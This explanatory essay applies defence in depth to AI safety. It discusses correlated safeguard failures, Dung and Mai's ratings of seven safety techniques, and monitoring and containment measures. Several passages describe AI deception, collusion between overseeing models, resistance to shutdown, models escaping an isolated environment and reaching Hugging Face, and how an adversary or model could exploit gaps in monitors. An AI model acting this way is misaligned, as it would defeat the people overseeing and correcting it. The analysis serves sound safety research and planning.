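Nuclear power is the usual example of defence in depth, or protection in layers. Operators try to keep a reactor running normally, watch for faults that occur anyway, and prepare an emergency response in case they can't control the faults.

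James Reason, a British psychologist who studied accidents, pictured protections as slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice are the conditions in which that protection fails, and an accident happens only when the holes line up. The holes open, close and move because equipment wears out and tired people skip checks. Reason also stressed that managers' decisions can leave lasting holes long before an accident. For instance, a cut in the maintenance budget may weaken the alarms and the pumps at the same time.

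Dung and Mai argue that AI needs defence in depth because preventing a catastrophe takes an extremely high level of safety, and no single technique is likely to provide it. Even an excellent technique depends on people who make mistakes and hardware that breaks. They cite the 2025 International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which found that no existing method could reliably prevent even openly unsafe answers. The 2026 edition also favours layering safeguards because each safeguard has weaknesses.

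### What a shared cause does

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three safeguards fails on 10 percent of dangerous occasions, and that harm follows only if all three fail. If their failures are independent, the chance of harm is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 percent.

Now suppose that a fifth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables all three at once. This cause arises on 2 percent of occasions. On the other 98 percent, each safeguard fails about 8.2 percent of the time for reasons of its own, which keeps its overall failure rate at 10 percent:

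(0.10 − 0.02) ÷ 0.98 = 0.082

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.082³ = 0.0205.

All three safeguards now fail together about 2 percent of the time, roughly twenty times as often as before, even though each one is as reliable as it was.

| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a fifth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.00% |

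Adding safeguards after the third barely reduces the combined failure rate. Halving how often the shared cause occurs would reduce the rate for three safeguards to about 1 percent, while halving all their other failures would leave it at about 2 percent.

Dung and Mai give a more extreme example, comparing one technique that fails 1 percent of the time with ten that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the ten are independent, they all fail at once one time in ten billion. If they are perfectly correlated, they all fail 10 percent of the time, ten times as often as the single technique. A developer who spreads effort over ten mediocre safeguards is therefore betting that they fail for different reasons. Brainard's result about economic policy has the same exception, since a second instrument that always fails with the first adds nothing.

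They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails differently from the existing ones, even if it fails more often. Suppose a developer's safeguard misses 10 percent of dangerous actions. If the developer adds a second safeguard that misses only 5 percent, but the first misses all of those too, 5 percent still get through. If the developer instead adds one that misses 20 percent, independently of the first, only 2 percent get through.

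### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by different people would fail independently. Several programmers would each write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, and a computer would take a majority vote of the programs' answers. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independent failures in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

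Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before they accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 failed on fewer than one case in a thousand. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with far more than 99 percent confidence.

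Some students had made the same logical mistake. Others had made different mistakes that caused failures on the same awkward inputs. Keeping the students apart could not prevent this, because they all found the same parts of the problem hard.

Voting still helped. On average, a single version failed on about 700 cases in a million. Based on Knight and Leveson's counts, a majority vote among three randomly chosen versions would have failed on about 37. That nineteenfold improvement is worthwhile, but if the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed on only about one.

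This was one small program, and the students were not professional engineers, so the figures don't apply directly to AI. But AI developers have at least as much reason to expect shared faults. A company may use one of its models to check another, and both may have learned from much of the same text. Dung and Mai note that researchers have trained a model on feedback from an evaluator built from the same starting model. Two models built that way are probably less independent of each other than two students are.

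### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai released their analysis in October 2025 and published it in 2026. They asked which conditions would cause each of seven techniques for making AI systems safe through training or design to fail.

Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies already train language models: feedback from humans, feedback from another AI system, and weak-to-strong training, in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model that are associated with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.

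The other three would change more. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, on the theory that arguing for the truth is easier than arguing for a falsehood. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into parts that weaker AI systems can do. Developers train those systems on the combined result, then repeat the process with harder tasks. Scientist AI, a proposal by Bengio and others, would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world.

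The seven failure modes are conditions that might defeat more than one technique:

- Safety tax: developers can't or won't accept the cost of a technique.
- Capability jumps: AI systems become extremely capable, or improve in sudden leaps.
- Early deception: systems learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check each other cooperate against people.
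- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task causes misbehaviour in unrelated areas. In one experiment, models that learned to write insecure computer code also behaved badly elsewhere.
- Hard evaluation: judging a piece of work is about as hard as doing it.
- Dangerous generalisation: a system behaves well in situations like those it met in training, but badly in new ones.

In the table, "avoids" means that the condition should not defeat the technique, and "fails" means that it might.

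| Technique | Safety tax | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Dangerous generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Avoids | Fails | Fails | Avoids | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| AI feedback | Avoids | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weak-to-strong training | Avoids | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
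| Debate | Unclear | Fails | Avoids | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Representation engineering | Avoids | Avoids | Fails | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Fails |
| Scientist AI | Fails | Unclear | Avoids | Unclear | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| Iterated amplification | Fails | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids | Fails |

Human feedback avoids collusion because the training signal comes directly from people, but for the same reason it can't keep up with extreme capabilities. AI feedback might fail if one generation of models is far more capable than the last, because as far as Dung and Mai know, nobody has shown that it works when the evaluator is much weaker than the model it judges.

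Debate is rated well on deception because mathematical results show honest strategies winning under idealised assumptions. However, a human judge might understand almost nothing of a debate between superintelligent systems. Representation engineering is inexpensive and does not require anyone to judge difficult work, but a model that has already learned to deceive might fool it, and training with it might teach a model to deceive better. Scientist AI is meant to avoid deception by having no goals, and so no reason to deceive, but for the foreseeable future it would probably be much less capable than rival systems.

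### Two combinations

Suppose a developer combines human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, and the combination avoids a failure mode if at least one of the techniques does. All three avoid the safety tax, and human feedback also avoids collusion. None of them avoids the other five failure modes, so the combination avoids only two of the seven, the same two that human feedback avoids alone.

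Debate combined with representation engineering does far better. Representation engineering avoids five of the seven failure modes and debate avoids a sixth, early deception, leaving only dangerous generalisation. Dung and Mai therefore want more research on fitting debate into the usual way of training models.

The ratings are the two authors' judgements, which they call exploratory and uncertain. The text also contradicts the table in places. It lists deception and collusion as dangers for iterated amplification, but the table marks both as avoided. It lists capability jumps as a failure mode of Scientist AI, but the table marks this as unclear. These disagreements don't affect the two combinations above, but they weaken the claim that Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes. By the ratings in the text, iterated amplification has four and representation engineering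 has two.

Considering failure modes one at a time also makes a combination of safeguards look safer than it is. If models learn to deceive early, representation engineering may fail and leave debate as the only protection. If the debaters also collude, debate fails too. Both could easily happen together, since a system that hides its goals from people may have reasons to cooperate with another that does the same.

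The safety tax is an even harder case. According to the table, Scientist AI and representation engineering together avoid all seven failure modes, because representation engineering has a low safety tax and Scientist AI covers deception and generalisation. But adding representation engineering doesn't lower Scientist AI's safety tax. If developers reject Scientist AI because of that tax, they have only representation engineering, which doesn't cover deception or generalisation. The same could happen with debate, whose safety tax is still unclear.

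Unfortunately, the techniques that are easiest to combine are mostly the ones that fail together. Both kinds of feedback, weak-to-strong training and methods based on interpretability all fit today's training process, but debate and iterated amplification were designed for one that teaches abilities and good behaviour together. Nobody yet knows how well Scientist AI would fit with the rest. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might develop it, since they would face less pressure to keep up with competitors.

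They also recommend keeping some methods in reserve. If AI systems began resisting shutdown, for example, it would help to have ready a different training method that makes resistance less likely.

Their analysis leaves out monitoring, safety testing and government controls. These work differently from training, so they may complement it better than another training method would.

### An adversary that looks for the holes

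The objection to defence in depth is that an intelligent adversary can make unrelated safeguards fail at once. Unlike an accident, someone trying to misuse an AI model looks for gaps in its safeguards, and a misaligned model might too. Even if the safeguards have nothing technical in common, the adversary chooses when and how to attack, and that choice becomes the shared cause of their failure.

Persistence alone would help the adversary a lot. With three independent safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time, one random attempt succeeds 0.1 percent of the time. In a thousand such attempts, the chance of at least one success is

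1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63.

An intelligent adversary would presumably do better than random attempts.

A defender can reply that the adversary may not know which safeguards exist or when they fail. It has to act without knowing whether it has prepared for all of them, and a failed attempt may give it away. Suppose half of all failed attempts lead the defender to shut the adversary out for good. Its chance of ever succeeding is then only

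0.001 ÷ (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.5) = 0.002,

or 0.2 percent, no matter how patient it is.

This is a good reply, but most of its strength comes from catching failed attempts. Secrecy is a weaker protection because companies publish a lot about their safeguards, and later models may learn from what they publish. A model that helps with safety research could also learn about the safeguards that way. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Shutting out an adversary has limits too, because a banned user may come back under another name, and a retrained model may only have learned to avoid the alarms.

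### The case that the whole system is safe

In a safety case, a developer has to argue, in a form others can check, that its safeguards together make a particular system safe. Listing the safeguards doesn't show that they are enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) limits the argument to deployment in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power and recommends them for both company policy and government regulation.

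OpenAI moved toward safety cases after its models broke out of an isolated test environment in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft would be difficult, because new abilities bring new complications.

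The technical part of the proposal combines alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out the details:

- In alignment training, developers would check the training data and avoid rewarding models for cheating. They would also track whether models recognise tests, and stop if this passes a set limit.
- For containment, they would strengthen the isolated environments in which models train, and use their own models to look for gaps.
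- For monitoring, an automatic system would watch for misbehaviour, alert a person on call and pause the run before it causes harm.

Safeguards can damage each other in ways that a simple count would miss. OpenAI anticipated that alignment training could damage monitoring, so one of its rules hides a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward the model.

A September incident shows how one safeguard can help when another fails. A model in training got through a gap in its network restrictions and reached the live internet. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI said its monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But this is weak evidence of how often monitoring works, because a breach that got past both safeguards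 might never have been discovered.

OpenAI also replayed the July incident with its newer safeguards, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the models escaped. In the original incident, the models broke into Hugging Face more than 30 hours after that point. The result is encouraging, although the people who improved the safeguards already knew what had happened in July.

Some layers don't back each other up at all. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes a monitoring system in which classifiers look for suspicious activity and pass it on to automated investigators. If the investigators see only what the classifiers pass on, they can dismiss false alarms but can't catch anything the classifiers missed. Suppose there are three such stages and each recognises 90 percent of the real problems it sees. Together they recognise only

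0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73,

and miss 27 percent. Three separate monitors that could each raise the alarm, and failed independently, would miss 0.1 percent. This is a good reason for the proposal's request that live monitoring miss as little as possible, even at the cost of more false alarms.

Stopping a model also has to work when other things have failed. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report from November, says OpenAI built a control that can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is in the shared system that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

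The September proposal covers only reinforcement learning. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation because it can't yet be sure that a model is aligned. Isolation becomes much weaker once people use the model for real work, because the model then needs wider access. A safety case for training therefore can't simply be applied to public use.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought carrying out the whole proposal would be a huge improvement on current practice. But he did not think it would be a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, and he worried about relying on lists of known risks. He also wanted OpenAI to treat an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. Each further attempt raises the chance that one succeeds, and a developer that records only successful breaches loses its best chance to act before that happens.

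In November OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations examine its safeguards alongside its own safety cases. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access fell short of what the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. One of the four, Apollo Research, will test whether models could secretly work against their developers. It will assess four claims:

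1. Training did not give models a reason to subvert their safeguards.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during use inside the company.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The four claims supporting the safety case are partly correlated, though they look separate. If the fourth is false, the evidence for the second and third is much weaker, because a model that can hide its reasoning might also hide an attempt from the people looking for one.

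## How can a planner check for over-reliance?

Planners can look for over-reliance before they commit to a plan, while it is still easy to change. The six checks below are most useful in roughly the order given, because the first finds the assumptions that the later ones test. Only the second, the premortem, has much experimental evidence behind it, and that evidence is more modest than the technique's reputation suggests.

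### List what the plan cannot survive losing

Around 1990, James Dewar and others at RAND developed assumption-based planning to help the US Army plan as far as thirty years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) calls an assumption important if its failure would force significant changes to the plan. By this definition, "Our long-range weapons will be militarily effective" was important, because the plan would be in serious trouble if they weren't. The Army's plans would stay the same if it had to fight alone, so "The Army will fight combined with the forces of other nations" was not an important assumption.

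The planners next ask which important assumptions a plausible event could break during the life of the plan. For each of these assumptions, they choose a "signpost", an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption getting weaker or stronger. They also decide what they can do now to protect the assumption, and how to prepare in case it fails anyway.

One of their examples comes from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering an expensive offshore gas platform. The platform made sense only if gas prices held up, and prices depended partly on an informal European agreement to limit the Soviet share of the market to 35 percent. Shell's planners worked out that a reforming Soviet leader might end that limit. They listed people who could become one, including Mikhail Gorbachev, so they knew whose rise to watch for. Impressive stories like this one rarely include the signposts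 that came to nothing.

When RAND tried the method on an Army concept for future warfare, it found 23 assumptions, eight of which were not stated in the concept. This is evidence that the method uncovers hidden assumptions, but not that it leads to better plans. Dewar and colleagues admit that nothing done in the short term can "prove" that a planning method works. They judged theirs a success because planners found it useful. That is a weak test, since planners might also like a method that merely reassured them.

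The easiest way to evade the check is to leave an awkward assumption off the list. The Army's concept relied on the assumption that a separate Army would still exist in fifteen years, which Dewar and colleagues classed as "suppressed". Leaders can also strike off dangers that seem far-fetched, as the disappearance of the Soviet threat in Europe once did. Or planners can choose a signpost whose appearance people could always dispute. For example, even if the United Nations stepped into each of the next seven conflicts, people could still disagree about whether it had replaced the United States as the world's policeman.

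### Imagine that the plan has failed

In a premortem, a team is briefed on a plan, and the leader then tells them that the project has failed spectacularly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down reasons for the failure. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time until the leader has recorded them all.

The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the premortem. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a project to provide software for military air-campaign planners. One team member had sat silently through a long first meeting, but in the premortem he warned that the software would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. It turned out that the developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention.

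Klein also cited a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins explains in *The premortem* that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who imagined that it might happen. Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", but the experiment did not measure this, because the researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. Someone who lists thirteen reasons instead of ten may have found three more dangers or just made three more bad guesses.

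Better evidence came in 2016, when Gallop and Bischoff gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find risks, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both, and they were better at spotting the rare, serious problems that people had missed in the real project the exercise was based on. The study used only one scenario, but it tested roughly what a planner wants from a premortem.

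Premortems also reduce confidence. Collins describes a study in which 178 students assessed a plan for a flu lockdown, and a premortem reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) found in an experiment with 53 students that a premortem reduced confidence more than imagining success did. Lower confidence helps only if the planner had too much to begin with. In the lockdown study, confidence recovered most in the premortem group once the students had thought of solutions.

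People can do a premortem without learning much about their own mistakes. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies with 2,345 participants, who made sports predictions, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made participants less confident but more likely to blame their imagined failure on things they could not control, such as bad luck or the weather. Those who did premortems did no more to improve their results than the other participants. The studies tested individuals rather than planning teams, but military planners can also blame failure on things outside their control. A leader can partly guard against this by asking for a second list of only those causes within the organisation's control.

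Miller and Rosenblum (2017), two former American defence officials, write in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* that Miller's outside review team held premortems in about two dozen reviews of military concepts and learned something new from every one. But they warn that opponents of a plan can use the list of failures against it, or that someone may leak the list, so they held their premortems quietly and kept no written record. This probably made people franker, but it also meant that nobody could later check which warnings the planners had ignored.

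### Let outsiders measure the results

The people who run an instrument usually know the most about it but also have the strongest reasons to think well of it. A planner should have someone outside the organisation that runs it choose the cases, examine the raw records and report to whoever divides the budget. Dewar and colleagues recommend something similar for some signposts. For instance, the officers who write Army doctrine may do better to leave monitoring foreign technology to intelligence specialists.

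The Butt Report is good evidence that outsiders can find a failure hidden by an organisation's own reports. Nobody seems to know how often outsiders succeed, because the famous cases are the ones in which they found something.

An organisation can undermine outside measurement by controlling which records the assessors see, by hiring assessors who hope for more work from it, or by asking them to measure the wrong thing. An independent auditor of the German submarine campaign in the summer of 1917 would have confirmed that the navy was sinking as many tons of shipping as it had promised, but the planners needed to know whether Britain was running short of bread.

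### Fix the result and the date in advance

Before the work starts, planners can set a stopping condition by writing down a result, a date and what will happen to the money and people if the instrument falls short. This commits them to act, whereas a signpost only shows them that an assumption is weakening.

Harris gave a date for bringing Germany to the point of surrender, but the Allies had not agreed what he would lose if he missed it. Holtzendorff's date was August 1917, but by then the United States was already in the war, so Germany could no longer undo the decision. The date therefore has to come while planners can still change course.

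Owners of an instrument can evade the condition by setting a very low standard, or by repeating the test until they pass. Suppose a safeguard has to catch 80 percent of the test cases but really catches only 70 percent. With 20 cases, it will pass by luck about 24 percent of the time. If its owners can take the test three times and report the best result, the chance rises to

1 − 0.76³ = 0.56.

With 200 cases, it would pass a single test by luck only about once in a thousand attempts.

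### Ask what a tenth of the budget would do elsewhere

For the fifth check, the planner asks the people who would run the next-best instrument what they could achieve with a tenth of the main instrument's budget, then asks the main instrument's owners what they would lose without that tenth. The planner should compare these two answers rather than the instruments' average returns, because the main instrument's average can be high even when the last tenth of its budget adds little.

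Blackett made a similar calculation of how many ships one Liberator could save, and it helped change Portal's mind. Brainard's result also supports the check, because it shows that even a much less certain instrument deserves some effort if its errors are independent of the first one's.

Defenders of the main instrument may say that the alternative has no record of success, even though it has never had the funding to build one. They may also object that a tenth of the budget is too little to achieve anything. This is sometimes true, and the planner should then ask for the smallest sum that would be enough.

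### Compare plans across many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for planners who can't put reliable probabilities on what will happen, a situation specialists call deep uncertainty. Analysts use a computer model to run each plan through hundreds of possible futures. They look for the combinations of conditions in which it fails, change the plan and run it again. The aim is a plan that does acceptably well in most of these futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

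RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) describes how the Inland Empire Utilities Agency in Southern California used the method. The agency's plan had assumed that the climate would stay much the same. It intended to use 75 percent more groundwater and more than six times as much recycled water by 2025.

RAND's team ran the plan through 200 futures in which less rain fell. They counted the plan as too expensive if it cost more than $3.75 billion over 35 years, about 20 percent more than the agency expected to pay. The plan exceeded that limit in nearly 120 of the futures. High costs were most likely when rainfall dropped sharply, climate change greatly reduced imported water, and less rain soaked into the ground.

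The team then added a rule that the agency would save more water and capture more storm water if its water surplus, averaged over five years, fell below a set level. With this rule, the number of futures in which the plan was too expensive dropped from about 120 to 30. Making every proposed improvement at once removed almost all the failures, though RAND noted that this might take too much staff time and political capital.

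The study is also some of the best evidence for fixing a trigger in advance. But the 120 failures do not mean the plan had a 60 percent chance of failing, because the team tested only drier futures and did not say how likely each one was. The simulated managers also obeyed the rule every time, while real managers may find reasons to wait another year.

### An invented example

In this invented example, an AI developer wants to let AI agents write code inside its own network. All 40 of its safety staff work on a monitor that reads the agents' written reasoning and stops agents that plan something forbidden. In the staff's own tests, the monitor catches 95 percent of harmful actions.

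The staff start by listing their assumptions. The company would pay for the monitor even if it cost twice as much, so the assumption about its cost isn't important in Dewar's sense. But the plan would fail if the agents did harm without writing down any sign of it. The staff choose a warning sign for this, which is the share of hard tasks that the agents can solve without writing out their reasoning. That share is now 20 percent, and a rise would mean that the agents depend less on the text the monitor reads.

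For the premortem, the leader asks the group to imagine that an agent has copied customer data out of the network without setting off an alert. Most people blame the model for becoming unexpectedly devious. When the leader asks for causes within the company's control, an engineer mentions that another team plans to reward the agents for reasoning that customers find reassuring. This could teach the agents to hide their problems, so the company drops the plan.

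Outside testers then write 200 harmful actions of their own, and the monitor catches 172 of them, or 86 percent. The company's 95 percent figure came from cases its staff had also used to improve the monitor.

The company will soon switch to a new model, so it sets a stopping condition. If the monitor catches fewer than 160 of 200 fresh cases on 1 March, the staff can't ask for a retest, and 12 of the 40 will work on a second monitor that watches what the agents do instead of what they write.

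Next, the company asks what four people could do with the second monitor now. A rough version catches 11 of the 28 actions that the first monitor missed, or about 40 percent. Losing four people would raise the first monitor's misses from 14 to 15 percent, so the two together would miss

0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09, or 9 percent.

The company moves the four people and compares this plan with three others across different futures. The table shows the percentage of harmful actions that get past both monitors, assuming that the second monitor works equally well in every future and that the two miss actions independently. A plan's regret is how much worse it does than the best plan in the same future.

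| Staff | Reasoning stays readable | Partly readable | Unreadable | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 on reasoning | 14 | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| 36 on reasoning, 4 on actions | 9 | 25 | 60 | 20 |
| 28 on reasoning, 12 on actions | 14 | 22 | 40 | 5 |
| 8 in each of five teams | 25 | 35 | 50 | 16 |

The company keeps four people on the second monitor, though a cautious company would put twelve there at once. Four works best while the reasoning stays readable, and the company relies on the March test to decide when to change. The risk is that the reasoning becomes unreadable before March and nobody notices.

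In March, the monitor catches only 148 of the 200 cases. Its builders say the new cases were unusually hard, and they may be right. The company follows its rule anyway, and the second team grows from four people to twelve.

### What the checks cost

A premortem might take an hour, but outside measurement can take months, which planners don't always have. Eisenhower, for instance, could not have waited for a full study of every railway target before the Normandy landings. Miller and Rosenblum warn that people may drag out a review in a futile effort to remove every risk, and that a very low-risk plan may have little or no upside.

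Acting on the checks can also spread effort too thinly. If an instrument does nothing below a certain scale, taking a tenth of its budget may make it ineffective and gain very little elsewhere. When the conditions that favour concentration hold, a planner should be willing to run the checks and leave the budget alone.

A committee can misuse the results as well. Each team can point to a future where its own instrument would matter, and the easiest way to end the argument is to give every team a share. In the invented example, this produces five teams of eight, three of which work on things that can't stop a harmful agent this year. Putting 28 people on reasoning and 12 on actions does better in all three futures, but the even split could still look prudent in a report because its largest regret is smaller than that of the plan the company chose. To choose the better plan, whoever divides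 the budget has to be able to give three of the teams nothing.
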